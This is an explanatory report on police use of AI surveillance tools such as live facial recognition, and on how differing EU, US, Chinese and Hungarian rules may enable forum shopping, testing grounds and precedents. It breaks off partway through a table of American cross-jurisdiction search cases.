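# How differing national rules on police AI create testing grounds, export markets and precedents

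## What the tools do and why the place of use matters

Police and security agencies in many countries use software to recognise faces, read number plates, analyse video and estimate where crime will happen. The legal limits on these tools vary widely. Police in one country might be allowed to scan every face on a shopping street, while police in another are not. Some people argue that these differences affect other countries too, because they let companies and governments test the tools in some places, sell them abroad and set examples for others to follow.

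Police AI matters because police, border and security agencies are the main users of state coercive power, the power to stop, search, detain, punish or exclude people. The software has no such power itself, but officers may act on its alerts, and the tools greatly increase the number of occasions for acting. On 22 January 2026 London's police scanned about 24,000 faces in five hours on one street in Croydon, according to the Metropolitan Police log *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026). *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six systems from the United States to China and similarly concludes that AI does not originate authoritarian practices but can extend their reach and cut their cost.

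### Recognising a face, live or after the event

Live facial recognition compares the faces of passers-by with a watchlist in real time. EU law calls it real-time remote biometric identification. The steps below follow OSAC's *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024), a guide from the US committees that develop forensic science standards.

1. Officers build the watchlist, a set of reference photographs of the people they are looking for.
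2. Cameras film people walking through a small patch of ground. At the resolution the software needs, a two-megapixel camera covers a strip only one to two metres wide.
3. Software detects each face and converts it into a template, a set of numbers that represents its features.
4. The software compares that template with those on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.
5. If a score passes a threshold that the police have set, the system raises an alert. If none does, a well-designed system deletes the face and its template at once.
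6. An operator compares the two pictures, and an officer decides whether to approach the person.

Retrospective facial recognition compares a face from a stored image with a database after the event. The image may come from a security camera, a phone, a doorbell or social media. The system uses templates and scores in the same way as live recognition, but it checks one unknown face against millions of known ones instead of checking every passer-by against a short list. British forces run more than 25,000 such searches a month on their national database, according to the Home Office factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025). The system returns the most similar faces, a trained operator reviews them, and an investigator treats any match as a lead.

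### Why most alerts can be wrong

Suppose 100,000 people walk past the cameras and 20 of them are on the watchlist. The system has a 90% hit rate, so it raises an alert for nine in ten of the wanted people who pass. Its false alarm rate is 0.1%, so it also raises an alert, called a false positive, for one in every thousand people who are not on the list.

- True alerts: 20 × 0.90 = 18
- False alerts: 99,980 × 0.001 ≈ 100
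- Share of alerts that are right: 18 ÷ (18 + 100) ≈ 15%

Even when the system works properly, a tiny error rate applied to a huge number of innocent people produces more alerts than a high hit rate applied to 20 wanted people. With 200 wanted people in the crowd, about 64% of the same system's alerts would be correct. The 0.1% error rate is the ceiling for most situations in the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), the professional guidance for forces in England and Wales.

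A lower threshold catches more wanted people but also stops more innocent ones. Measured rates come from the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), a British test of a commercial product. The laboratory used video of 401 volunteers who had walked past police cameras in London and Cardiff. The table applies these rates, scaled to a watchlist of 18,000, to the same crowd.

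| Threshold | Hit rate | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1 in 830 | 19 | 120 | 13% |
| 50 | 91.7% | 1 in 1,900 | 18 | 53 | 26% |
| 55 | 89.3% | 1 in 5,700 | 18 | 18 | 50% |
| 60 | 86.7% | 1 in 20,000 | 17 | 5 | 78% |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 means missing about one or two more wanted people and sparing some 115 others a false alert. That seems worthwhile, though the false alert rates at the highest thresholds are uncertain because the laboratory recorded only seven false alerts at 55 and two at 60. It also found that errors at lower thresholds were unevenly distributed between groups. At 50, with the full test list of 180,000 photographs, the false alert rate was 0.52% for all volunteers and 2.67% for Black women. At 55 and above, the laboratory found no statistically significant difference between groups,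 but it was unlikely to detect one with so few false alerts.

London's record is much better than the worked example. In 2024–25 the city's police had 2,077 alerts and judged 2,067 of them correct, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office. Those alerts led to 962 arrests. But nobody knows how many wanted people walked past without an alert, and forces can estimate that number only by sending volunteers through the crowd. Operators also decide which alerts count as false, and they can be mistaken.

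By contrast, the British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces in a trial at London railway stations and got one alert, which was false, as the campaign group Big Brother Watch reported in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The false alarm rate per face scanned was excellent, but the system produced no correct alerts.

The threshold is therefore a policy choice, shaped by who sets it and the pressure they are under. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that British police chiefs raised the threshold for retrospective searches in 2024, after tests showed more wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The software stayed the same throughout, but the higher threshold cut the bias significantly. It also cut the share of searches that produced a possible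 match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the next month.

### Tools that look for something other than a face

Algorithmic video surveillance flags set events in camera images, such as an intrusion or an abandoned bag, without identifying people. *Déploiement de caméras « augmentées » ou « intelligentes » sur la voie publique* (2024), from the French data protection authority (CNIL), makes the same distinction. It defines "augmented" cameras as those that detect shapes, objects or movements, and excludes biometric recognition. Developers usually train such software on example images, so their choice of images helps determine what it treats as suspicious. France's national human rights commission (CNCDH) raises this point in its *Avis sur la surveillance de l'espace public* (2024). If hooded people often appear in the training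 footage of worrying situations, the software may come to treat a hood as a sign of risk. The commission adds that the danger depends on the event being detected, and that detecting fires is very different from following a person from camera to camera.

Number-plate readers turn an image of a plate into text, record the time and place, and check the plate against a list of wanted vehicles. A single reading reveals little, but thousands of cameras with a shared, searchable history can show a car's movements over weeks, which makes the network more intrusive than any one device. Flock Safety, a private American company, has cameras in more than 6,000 US cities, and many of its customers are businesses and residents' associations. Police must log a reason for each search, but investigations cited by Sania and colleagues found entries too vague for auditors to do much with.

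Predictive policing software estimates where crime will happen or who is likely to commit it. It relies on past records, so heavy policing of a district can produce data that leads the software to recommend more policing there. A wrong estimate is also harder to expose than a wrong facial recognition match, because there is no photograph to check it against.

Data fusion links the other four kinds of sensor by merging separate datasets, so that a search in one reaches the others. The best-known case is the police platform in Xinjiang, in western China, which combines biometric, medical, utility and location records. According to the investigations that Sania and colleagues reviewed, the platform used simple rules rather than machine learning to pick out people for detention. The harm came from the breadth of the data and from what officials did with the results.

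### What police hope for and what critics fear

Police want to find people they are already looking for with fewer officers. The Home Office factsheet credits live facial recognition with more than 1,300 arrests in London between January 2024 and September 2025, and with finding a missing 14-year-old in Wales who was at high risk of exploitation. France has about 90,000 public security cameras, far more than people can watch, and promoters of video analysis present it as a substitute for human viewers.

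Evidence that the tools reduce crime is weaker than evidence that they produce arrests. London's police fixed cameras to street furniture in Croydon for six months. Their announcement, *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, reported more than 170 arrests and a 10.5% fall in local crime compared with the year before. A before-and-after comparison in a single area cannot show how much of that fall the cameras caused.

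Many critics would object to a system even if it made no errors. CNCDH fears that people will lose the ability to move and protest anonymously, and that private vendors will take on part of a core state function. Errors also harm people. Shaun Thompson, a London anti-knife-crime activist, said he was held for 30 minutes and made to prove his identity after a false match. The pressure group Liberty wants independent approval before each live use and a short list of permitted purposes.

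Supporters and opponents of police facial recognition both claim public backing. Home Office research in 2025 found 64% in favour of it and 11% against, while a July 2026 poll cited by Liberty found more people opposed than not to scanning high streets when there is no imminent threat. The results are compatible because the second question was about a much more specific practice.

### The argument in five premises

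The argument that the place of use matters rests on five claims: rules differ between jurisdictions; actors can choose among those jurisdictions; permissive places yield data, experience and reputation; products made there are sold elsewhere; and early use becomes a precedent that shapes wider norms. Any of these could be true while the next is false, and they need different kinds of evidence.

Regulatory divergence means lasting differences between jurisdictions in what the law allows for the same technology and use. A use that stays lawful in one place and unlawful in another for years would be evidence of divergence, while exemptions or lax enforcement that leave police doing much the same in both would be evidence against it. The type of government is a poor guide to these differences. In *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* (2022), Feldstein found that 52 of the 97 countries known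 to have AI surveillance were democracies.

**Actors can choose.** Forum shopping means choosing to act in one jurisdiction because its rules are more favourable than those of another available jurisdiction. This is the hardest premise to prove because it is a claim about motive. Good evidence would be a document in which the actor gives the rules as its reason, or a project that moves soon after a ban. Evidence of another reason, such as a paying customer or a local security threat, would weaken the claim. Feldstein stresses such domestic causes. A firm that sells to its own country's police has usually not chosen a forum. It may still benefit from regulatory arbitrage, which means gaining from a difference between rules, whether or not the actor moves.

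**Permissive places make useful testing grounds.** A testing ground is a place where a tool is tried on real people and the data, experience or reputation gained is used elsewhere. OSAC notes that measuring a false alarm rate takes thousands or tens of thousands of passers-by, which makes a closed trial with volunteers almost impracticable. The gains can also extend beyond the first product. London's police collected the video behind the table above in 2022 to evaluate software from the Japanese company NEC, and the laboratory reused it in 2026 to test a competitor's.

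Some supporters of the technology accept this premise but draw the opposite conclusion. Gikay (2026), in a submission to a Home Office consultation, argues that bans would have denied British police the experience and evidence that good safeguards depend on. The premise would be weaker if results from one place did not hold in another, or if trials under strict rules were equally useful. There is some sign of the first problem, as the laboratory's hit rate ranged from 84% to 93% between deployments in the same country.

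**Products made there are sold elsewhere.** Evidence for this would be a contract abroad for the same product, ideally with the earlier trial in the sales pitch. Exports alone are not enough. Feldstein reports Chinese surveillance technology in more than eighty countries, but also low prices and state subsidies, which could explain the sales without any testing ground. Export controls, which forbid the sale of an item abroad or require a licence for it, could stop these sales if they covered the relevant items.

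**Early use becomes a precedent.** A precedent here is an earlier use or rule, not necessarily a court ruling, that later decision-makers cite, copy or treat as normal. A later law that borrows wording from an earlier one would be strong evidence of this, as would a minister citing another country's trial. Similar decisions reached independently would be evidence against it, as would an early use that alarmed other governments into a ban.

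Timing alone proves little. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* links the release of the Croydon results to an official effort to legitimise wider use, but those results cannot have prompted the Home Office's purchase of 40 more camera vans, which it announced in January 2026, two months before the pilot ended. The railway trial is more suggestive. Weeks after the report of no correct alerts, the British Transport Police extended the trial to the Underground and prolonged it until November, according to Police Professional's *BTP expands facial recognition trial to Underground* (2026). The force said it wanted to see how the system performed in a different transport environment. That may be ordinary caution about a small sample, or the practice may be becoming normal before it has shown results.

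## How the rules differ in the European Union, the United States and China

Of the five premises, the claim that rules differ is the easiest to check, because governments publish most of their rules. Regulatory divergence can take four forms:

- One country bans a practice that another permits.
- Both ban it, but one gives its police or intelligence services wider exceptions.
- Both have the same text, but only one enforces it.
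- One has no specific rule, and police rely on general powers, as British forces have done with live facial recognition.

Comparing statutes shows the bans and exceptions but not where enforcement is weak. It can also make a country without a specific rule on police AI look more permissive than it is, because constitutions and general privacy law still apply.

### The European Union's ban and its exceptions

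The EU's AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages. Article 5 lists the practices it prohibits. One of them is the use of live facial recognition by police in places open to the public, with three exceptions. The law firm page Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* reproduces the wording, under which police may use the technology only:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people;
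- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine terrorist threat;
- to find or identify someone suspected of a crime on a list annexed to the Act, if the maximum sentence in that country is at least four years in prison.

The annexed list has 16 entries, among them murder, rape, terrorism and armed robbery. Shoplifting and vandalism are not on it.

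Even when one of these exceptions applies, a police force may use its cameras this way only if its country has a law that permits it. The force must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database, and get authorisation for each use from a judge or an independent administrative authority. In an urgent case it may start without authorisation and apply within 24 hours, but if the request is refused, it must stop at once and delete the data. Each use must have limits of time, place and people, and police may not take a decision that harms someone based only on an alert.

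A country that passes no such law therefore keeps a complete ban, and a country that passes one may make it stricter than the Act. The EU has in effect set an upper limit on police powers and expects countries to differ below it. Denmark and Ireland are partly outside this limit. The German regulator's *Prohibited practices* explains that the ban on live police use rests on the EU treaty's data protection article, whereas most of the other bans in Article 5 rest on its internal market article. Denmark and Ireland have opt-outs from EU police cooperation that cover rules based on the data protection article, so the ban does not bind Danish police, and it binds Irish police only where Ireland has joined the cooperation rules concerned.

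Article 5 also bans software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or assessing personality traits. WilmerHale's memo *Prohibited AI Practices* (2024) describes an exception for tools that support a human assessment of someone whom objective, verifiable facts already link to a crime. Police therefore may not use a score built only from a man's address, age and friends to predict whether he will offend, but a detective may use software to help weigh the evidence against a named suspect. The law is less clear on software that adds an old arrest to the same profile, and the courts will have to decide how much extra information takes a system out of the ban. The ban generally does not cover predictive policing that ranks streets rather than people.

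The ban on untargeted face scraping is simpler because it has no exception for police. Nobody may use AI to build or expand a facial recognition database by collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet or security camera footage. Clearview AI, an American company that sells police a search engine for billions of online photographs, uses this method. The ban does not cover databases that a government assembles from its own passport and identity card photographs.

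The Act has two further gaps. WilmerHale notes that it bans only police use of live recognition, not placing such a system on the market, so a European company may build and sell a product that its local police cannot use. Sales outside the EU raise separate questions of export control. The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whichever body operates them, though it applies if police use the same system for ordinary law enforcement. A government could still be tempted to assign protest monitoring to an intelligence service. A 2020 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on bulk phone data offers some protection, since it held that merely invoking national security does not free a government from EU law. But that case concerned an older directive with a differently worded exclusion, and nobody knows whether the court would read the AI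 Act the same way.

### What applies now and what the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act for the first time in substance, through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It left the police bans alone. It postponed the duties attached to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many law enforcement tools, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) explains. The Slovenian regulator's page, AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the new dates. Together with the older ones they make this timetable:

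| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on live police recognition, profiling-only prediction and face scraping |
| 2 August 2025 | Penalties for breaking the bans |
| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, on AI-made sexual images, with no bearing on police surveillance |
| 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | High-risk duties, including those for most police tools |
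| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for high-risk systems that public authorities already use |

For police, the most important delayed rule is probably the one on retrospective facial recognition. Under the Act, a force that searches stored footage for a suspect will need authorisation from a judge or administrative authority within 48 hours, unless it is making a first identification from facts directly linked to the crime. The Act will also ban untargeted searches with no link to an offence. Until December 2027, those limits come only from national law and the EU's general data protection rules for police. Each member state also decides whether its regulators may fine public authorities at all, which leaves a gap in the penalties.

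### Hungary as a test of enforcement

On 18 March 2025, six weeks after the bans took effect, Hungary's parliament passed a law that seemed to challenge one of them. The law, aimed mainly at Budapest Pride, prohibited any assembly that breached the country's 2021 restrictions on showing homosexuality or gender change to minors. People who attended a banned assembly risked a fine of up to €500, according to the EU criminal law journal eucrim's *Hungary*, and police gained the power to use facial recognition against suspects in any petty offence. Until then the power had covered only petty offences punishable by detention. Part of the change, published in the official gazette Magyar Közlöny, deletes the reference to detention from a heading in the facial recognition act.

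EDRi's *New biometric surveillance laws in Hungary*, a legal analysis from a network of European digital rights groups, describes how Hungarian police use facial recognition to identify a suspect. They connect directly to the Hungarian Institute for Forensic Sciences and send a still image of a face. The institute's software converts the image into a template, compares it with a register made from identity cards, passports and driving licences, and returns codes for the five closest matches. The police decide which of them, if any, is the suspect. The institute's standard procedure requires two experts to agree on a match independently, but the automated route for petty offences does not.

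EDRi argues that the Hungarian system breaks the AI Act's ban on "real-time" identification, even though the software examines one still image at a time and so isn't live facial recognition in the ordinary sense. The Act's definition of "real-time" includes identification after a short delay. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a delay counts as significant at least once the person has probably left the place. Hungarian police routinely film demonstrations, and if they can send a frame to the institute from the street, they could identify marchers during the march.

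A second difficulty is that the Act's ban covers only the pursuit of criminal offences, and attending a banned march was a petty offence. EDRi replies that EU case law classifies an offence by its nature and penalty, whatever national law calls it. It adds that organising a banned assembly is a crime in Hungary, with a sentence of up to a year, and that cameras used to find organisers film everybody else too.

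The legal reasoning seems plausible, but there is little factual evidence for it. EDRi inferred from the statutes that police could search on the spot, and it had asked the police to confirm this under freedom of information rules. The AI Act bans the use of such searches, and a statute that leaves room for them does not show that any took place. *Challenging facial recognition in Hungary*, by ECNL, a European legal centre for civil society groups, adds that observers spotted facial recognition vans at the Budapest and Pécs marches in 2025. That is closer to evidence of use, but the presence of a van does not establish that police matched anyone's face on the spot. If officers searched the footage the next day, the search was retrospective, and the EU's authorisation rule for such searches had not begun to apply.

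Enforcement did not get far enough to settle any of this. According to heise online's *Pride parades*, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission would not hesitate to act to uphold EU law. ECNL coordinated an open letter from more than 40 organisations urging the Commission to investigate, and a year later it described Hungary's use of facial recognition as unchallenged. Hungary's supreme court, the Kúria, held that any appearance of homosexuality or transgender identity at an assembly was enough to make it illegal, according to the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *A gyülekezési joggal kapcsolatos jogszabály-módosítási javaslatok* (2026), a set of proposals from rights groups for repealing the law. The same document reports that the court upheld the ban on a Pécs march that also commemorated Holocaust victims.

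More than 100,000 people defied the ban in Budapest in June 2025, the Washington Blade (2025) reported. Prosecutors later charged the city's mayor, Gergely Karácsony, and an organiser of the Pécs march. It is hard to know whether the cameras deterred others, since publicity about the ban probably drew some people in.

In Hungary, an election changed the position more than the AI Act did. Voters removed Viktor Orbán's government on 12 April 2026. Nine days later the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Hungary's 2021 restrictions breached EU law, including the treaty article on the Union's basic values, but that case was not about facial recognition. Police accepted the 2026 Budapest Pride march. The law that had allowed them to ban the 2025 march was still in force on the morning of the 2026 one, according to Czene's *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest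 Pride-ot* (2026). Szabolcs Hegyi, a lawyer at the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, suspected that the change of government explained the different decision. The new prime minister, Péter Magyar, had said that police could have let the 2025 march go ahead under the existing rules, according to RTL.hu's *A Pride-törvény módosítását és az azonos neműek házasságát is megvitatná a kormány* (2026).

On 13 October 2026 Hungary's parliament removed the references to sexual and gender diversity from the child protection law, according to Meduza's *Hungary's parliament removes Viktor Orbán-era LGBTQ 'propaganda' restrictions* (2026). The ban on assemblies such as Pride relies on that law, so it should now prohibit little. The power to use facial recognition is in a separate act and appears to remain in force, even for offences as minor as jaywalking. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee and its partners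 had asked parliament to return that power to its earlier scope, but Meduza's article does not mention such a change. Vajdaság MA's *Elfogadta a magyar parlament az új gyermekvédelmi törvényt* (2026), which describes a package that amended six laws and passed by 139 votes to 51, does not mention one either.

### The United States: fifteen states and no federal statute

Congress has never passed a general law on police use of facial recognition, so federal limits come from the Constitution, above all the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to obtain a long record of a phone's locations. Spivack and Garvie (2023) argue from this ruling that following someone's face through a network of cameras may need a warrant too. The strongest objection also comes from *Carpenter*,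 because the court called its decision narrow and said it was not questioning conventional tools such as security cameras. The ruling also seems less applicable to a single scan of a crowd, which records where people were at one moment, than to weeks of tracking.

States have filled part of the gap, though published counts vary because they measure different things. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *Our privacy laws need upgrades* finds that 15 states limit or ban some police uses. The *Guide to State and Local Laws on Facial Recognition Technology* (2025), from the Security Industry Association, a trade body, counted 13 states and 23 local jurisdictions with laws specifically about facial recognition in December 2025. Michigan Public's *With no federal facial recognition law, states rush to fill void* (2025) gives a larger figure of 23 states, but it counts those with laws against the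 mass collection of biometric data, mainly by companies.

The fifteen US states that limit police use of facial recognition differ widely in their rules. By 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Status of State Laws on Facial Recognition Surveillance*, two only barred the software from police body cameras, six had one stronger limit and seven had several. The trade publication ID Tech reports that Montana and Utah require a warrant for most police uses. Maryland allows the software only in investigations of serious crime but does not require a warrant. Colorado prohibits continuous real-time surveillance of public places without a warrant. Massachusetts restricted use to its motor vehicle registry, which runs searches at the request of police, according to the Montana Legislature's *Other States on Facial Recognition*. Washington requires agencies to file public notice before they adopt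 the software.

City rules can be stricter. In 2019, San Francisco barred its departments from using facial recognition, and several other cities followed. These bans cover city employees but not state troopers or federal agents working in the same city. Detroit's rules came from a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested after a false match. Under the 2024 settlement, described in the Royal Examiner, officers cannot seek an arrest warrant based on a facial recognition result alone, or go straight from a result to showing a witness the suspect's picture.

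Some of the toughest American privacy law does not apply to police. Illinois requires companies to get written consent before they collect biometric data and lets individuals sue, but its statute exempts state and local government.

### Federal policy and the attempts to override the states

US federal agencies work under policies that the executive branch writes for itself. In December 2023, the Justice Department adopted an interim policy under which a facial recognition match cannot be the sole proof of someone's identity. Activity protected by the First Amendment, such as peaceful protest, cannot be the sole reason for a facial recognition search. The same year, the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the border and immigration agencies, issued a directive that required testing for bias and barred enforcement action based only on a match. The directive disappeared from the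 department's website in 2025, leaving outsiders unsure whether it was still in force. A broader White House budget office memorandum, issued in April 2025, requires agencies to test "high-impact" AI, assess its effects and keep a human in charge. It presumes that AI used to identify criminal suspects is high-impact. Agencies can waive these requirements, and the memorandum excludes national security systems.

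An administration can rewrite any of these documents without a vote, and people wronged by an agency usually cannot enforce them in court, so campaigners still want a statute. Representative Pramila Jayapal led a new push to halt federal use in September 2026, according to a headline listed in EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics*.

Congress has meanwhile considered pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a provision that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI for ten years. The provision covered AI systems and automated decisions in general, so it might well have applied to state limits on police software. The Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1, and an attempt to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed later that year. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive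 order that set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some broadband funding. An executive order cannot cancel a state statute without action by Congress or a court.

The order also called for a federal law to replace state rules, but proposed exempting the states' own procurement and use of AI. The White House's recommendations to Congress in March 2026 kept that exception and gave law enforcement as an example. If Congress followed them, Colorado could still require its police to get a warrant. Laws that restrict companies, such as those on biometric data, would be more vulnerable to pre-emption. The dispute over pre-emption is therefore mostly about developers, and the differences between American police forces would probably remain even if the federal government won.

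### China: strict with companies, lenient with police

Chinese law on facial recognition is more detailed than American federal law. Its most important instruments are the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, which treats faces as sensitive data, and two sets of rules from 2025. A State Council regulation on public security video systems took effect on 1 April, and measures on facial recognition followed on 1 June. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates the internet, wrote the measures with the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police.

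Under the measures, a company may scan faces only if it has a specific purpose and sufficient need. It must assess the risks beforehand, explain the processing and, if it relies on consent, get separate consent for the face scan. It cannot make a face scan the only way to prove identity if another method would serve the same purpose. It should normally keep the data on the device that collected it, and it must register with the authorities once it stores the faces of 100,000 people. For serious breaches, the 2021 law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover.

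These rules respond to complaints from ordinary people. In 2019 the law professor Guo Bing sued a wildlife park in Hangzhou that had replaced fingerprint entry with face scans for its annual ticket holders, and the courts ordered the park to delete the data. The protection is real, but it applies to a customer's dealings with a business. The measures also help the industry by exempting facial recognition research and algorithm training, although the 2021 law still covers both.

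The 2021 law and the measures permit cameras that identify people in public places only where public security requires them and visible signs are posted. Nobody may use the images for any other purpose without separate consent. These rules stop a shopping centre from using its security cameras to profile customers without their consent, but they hardly restrain the police, whose job is public security.

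The video regulation works similarly. It bans cameras in places such as hotel rooms, changing rooms and toilets, and requires operators to protect footage from leaks. Operators must also register their systems with the local police and keep recordings for at least 30 days, whereas European data protection law encourages deleting footage as soon as it has served its purpose. Under China's Data Security Law, also from 2021, organisations must cooperate when police or state security agencies need data to investigate crime or protect national security.

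The 2021 law applies to state bodies, including the police, and limits them to the data that their legal duties require. Police do not need consent to carry out those duties, and they can skip notifying people if notice would interfere with their work. If an agency breaks the rules, the law's main remedy is an order from a superior body or a data protection department to correct the fault, with discipline for the officials responsible. None of the three instruments requires police to get a judge's approval before scanning a crowd, and no regulator independent of the government supervises them. A defender of the system could say that it at least gives police a written standard of necessity, which most American states do not, but the police largely judge for themselves whether they have met it.

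### One demonstration under each set of rules

Suppose several thousand people march peacefully through a city centre. Police want to scan their faces as they pass and compare them with a watchlist of 50 people whom they suspect only of breaking shop windows at an earlier march.

In the European Union the answer depends on the offence, and vandalism is not on the AI Act's list of offences that can justify live scanning. In the United States it depends mostly on which state the march is in and which agency holds the cameras. In China the march itself first needs police permission under a 1989 law on assemblies. The table covers live scanning. In most of these places, police would face fewer obstacles if they filmed the march and searched the footage a day later.

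| Place | May police run the live scan? | Who decides beforehand | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU member state bound by the ban | No | Nobody can authorise it | A search for a suspect in a listed serious crime, with a national law and a judge's or independent authority's approval |
| Hungary under its 2025 law | Disputed; police could search stills of marchers for any petty offence | The police | A ruling on whether an on-the-spot search counts as real-time |
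| US state with no specific law | Probably, subject to the Constitution | The police department | A court ruling that extends *Carpenter* to crowds, or a new state law |
| Colorado | Not as continuous surveillance without a warrant | A judge | A warrant |
| US city that bans its own use | No for city police, but the ban does not bind federal agents | The city council | A change to the ordinance |
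| US federal agency | No general statute forbids it, but agency policy may | The agency | A new policy, or an act of Congress |
| China | Yes, if public security requires it | The police | An instruction from a higher authority |

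## What counts as forum shopping, tested on American policing

When rules differ this much, police, companies and governments could pick the ones that suit them. It is harder to show that anyone has done so, partly because people use "forum shopping" loosely. The term comes from private international law, which decides which country's or state's court hears a dispute and which law that court applies. A litigant who shops for a forum sues in the court whose rules most favour the claim.

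*Keeton v. Hustler Magazine* (1984) is a clear American example of forum shopping. A New York woman wanted to sue an Ohio company for libel, but the time limit had expired in every state except New Hampshire, which allowed six years. She sued there, although the magazine sold few of its copies in the state. The US Supreme Court let the case go ahead, even though she sought damages for sales nationwide, including in states where she could no longer sue.

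Forum shopping was lawful in that case, as it often is. Courts can limit it by declining cases that clearly belong elsewhere. Forum shopping in the looser, regulatory sense has no such check, because no judge routinely asks whether a vendor's product test belongs in the country where the vendor runs it.

### Regulatory arbitrage, ethics dumping and policy laundering

Regulatory arbitrage, unlike forum shopping, does not require choosing a place. For example, European companies may sell live facial recognition abroad that their own police cannot use. Völkerrechtsblog's *When AI Rules Diverge* (2026) argues that diverging AI rules let companies exploit permissive jurisdictions and still reach strict ones through intermediaries. It gives no example of a company that has done so, so its claim is a prediction.

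Ethics dumping means doing abroad what would be unacceptable at home. The European Commission coined the phrase in 2013 for research exported to countries with weaker safeguards. Floridi (2019), in *Translating Principles into Practices of Digital Ethics*, extended it to digital products and divided it into exporting the unethical research and importing its results. In one of his examples, a company trains face recognition on people's data in a country with weak privacy law, in a way that EU law would forbid, and then brings the trained algorithm back to the EU. The standard is ethical rather than legal. A company could be guilty of ethics dumping even if it went abroad for cheap labour and never looked at the local rules.

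Floridi also describes "ethics shopping", which means choosing among published ethical codes to justify what an organisation already does. Despite the similar name, it involves no change of place.

In policy laundering, a government that expects resistance at home gets a measure agreed in an international body, then brings it home as an obligation. Eurozine's *Walking on the dark side* traces its growth to the anti-terrorism cooperation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hosein (2004), in *The sources of laws*, lists it with modelling and forum shifting among the ways governments develop policies outside national debate and then adopt them locally. Biometric passports show how it can work. The international aviation standard required only a digital image of the face, but the EU added fingerprints in 2004, and travellers could easily have assumed that the whole package was an international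 requirement.

The same conduct can fit more than one of these terms. If Floridi's company went abroad because of EU privacy law, it was forum shopping as well as ethics dumping, and any money it saved was a gain from regulatory arbitrage. The move would not be policy laundering, because no government used an outside body to change the law.

### A three-part test

A claim of forum shopping in police technology should meet three conditions:

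1. The actor had at least two jurisdictions that it could really have used.
2. The difference in rules influenced the choice between them.
3. The actor used the result where the stricter rule applies.

The first condition excludes a police force that operates only where it is based. The second requires the rules to have made some difference, though they need not be the only reason. The third separates forum shopping from ordinary business in a permissive country. The result can be a match, a trained algorithm, or a reference that helps to win a contract.

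The third condition requires some evidence that the result came back to the stricter country, because the argument about divergence is that loose rules in one place weaken strict rules in another. Some critics may find this condition too generous to companies. A vendor that tests a dangerous product on people in a permissive country and sells it only there would not count as forum shopping, even though those people bear all the harm. That complaint is about the product or the country's law rather than about divergence.

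The conditions apply differently to each kind of actor. A vendor can often choose where to run a trial, usually for commercial reasons that are hard to separate from legal ones. A police force is tied to its own territory, so it shops by asking another force to do what it is not allowed to do itself. A government can give a task to an agency with looser rules, pay local authorities to adopt a tool, or disguise a policy's origin by passing it through an international body.

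### When a vendor gains by testing elsewhere

Suppose a vendor in a strict country can run its first trial at home or in a permissive country. The figures below are illustrative and in millions of euros.

| | Trial at home | Trial in the permissive country |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from the trial | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Value of the data and experience | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Compliance cost | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Expected reputational harm | 0 | −1.0 |
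| Expected loss of strict markets | 0 | −2.0 |
| Total | 1.5 | 3.5 |

There is a 10% chance that buyers in strict markets will shut the vendor out because of the trial, which would lose it €20 million, so the expected loss is €2 million. On these numbers the vendor still does €2 million better by going abroad, and it would do better at any chance of exclusion below 20%. A vendor with €100 million at stake in strict markets would break even at 4%. A vendor that sells nothing in those markets does not face this loss.

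The result is just as sensitive to the value of the data. If foreign data were worth €3 million instead of €5 million because the cameras, crowds or lighting abroad were too different from those at home, the two trials would be equally profitable.

The chance of exclusion is probably the easiest number for governments to change. Floridi points out that importing the results of unethical research is less visible than the research itself and so harder to control. If no police buyer asks where a vendor trained its software, the chance of exclusion is close to zero. Floridi proposes certifying the origin of digital products so that buyers can consider it.

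Völkerrechtsblog argues that large firms can easily afford compliance costs, while mid-sized ones must either limit where they operate or accept the legal risk. A start-up that cannot raise €2.5 million for the trial at home may see the permissive country as its only option. But going abroad also carries legal risk. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €290 million over its transfers of European drivers' data to the United States, and a vendor that sent Europeans' facial images abroad for training could face a similar case.

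### Searches by neighbouring police forces

The American cases provide better evidence than most because public records laws and lawsuits have revealed internal emails. The table applies the test to six of them.

| Case | Two usable jurisdictions? | Did the rules influence the choice? | Result used under the stricter rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin police and a suburban force, 2022–24 | Yes | Yes for six searches, unclear for seven | Yes |
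| San Francisco police and outside agencies, 2020–21 | Yes | Probably | No, the searches found nobody |
| New Orleans police and a private camera network, 2023–25 | No, both were in the same city | Probably in part | Yes |
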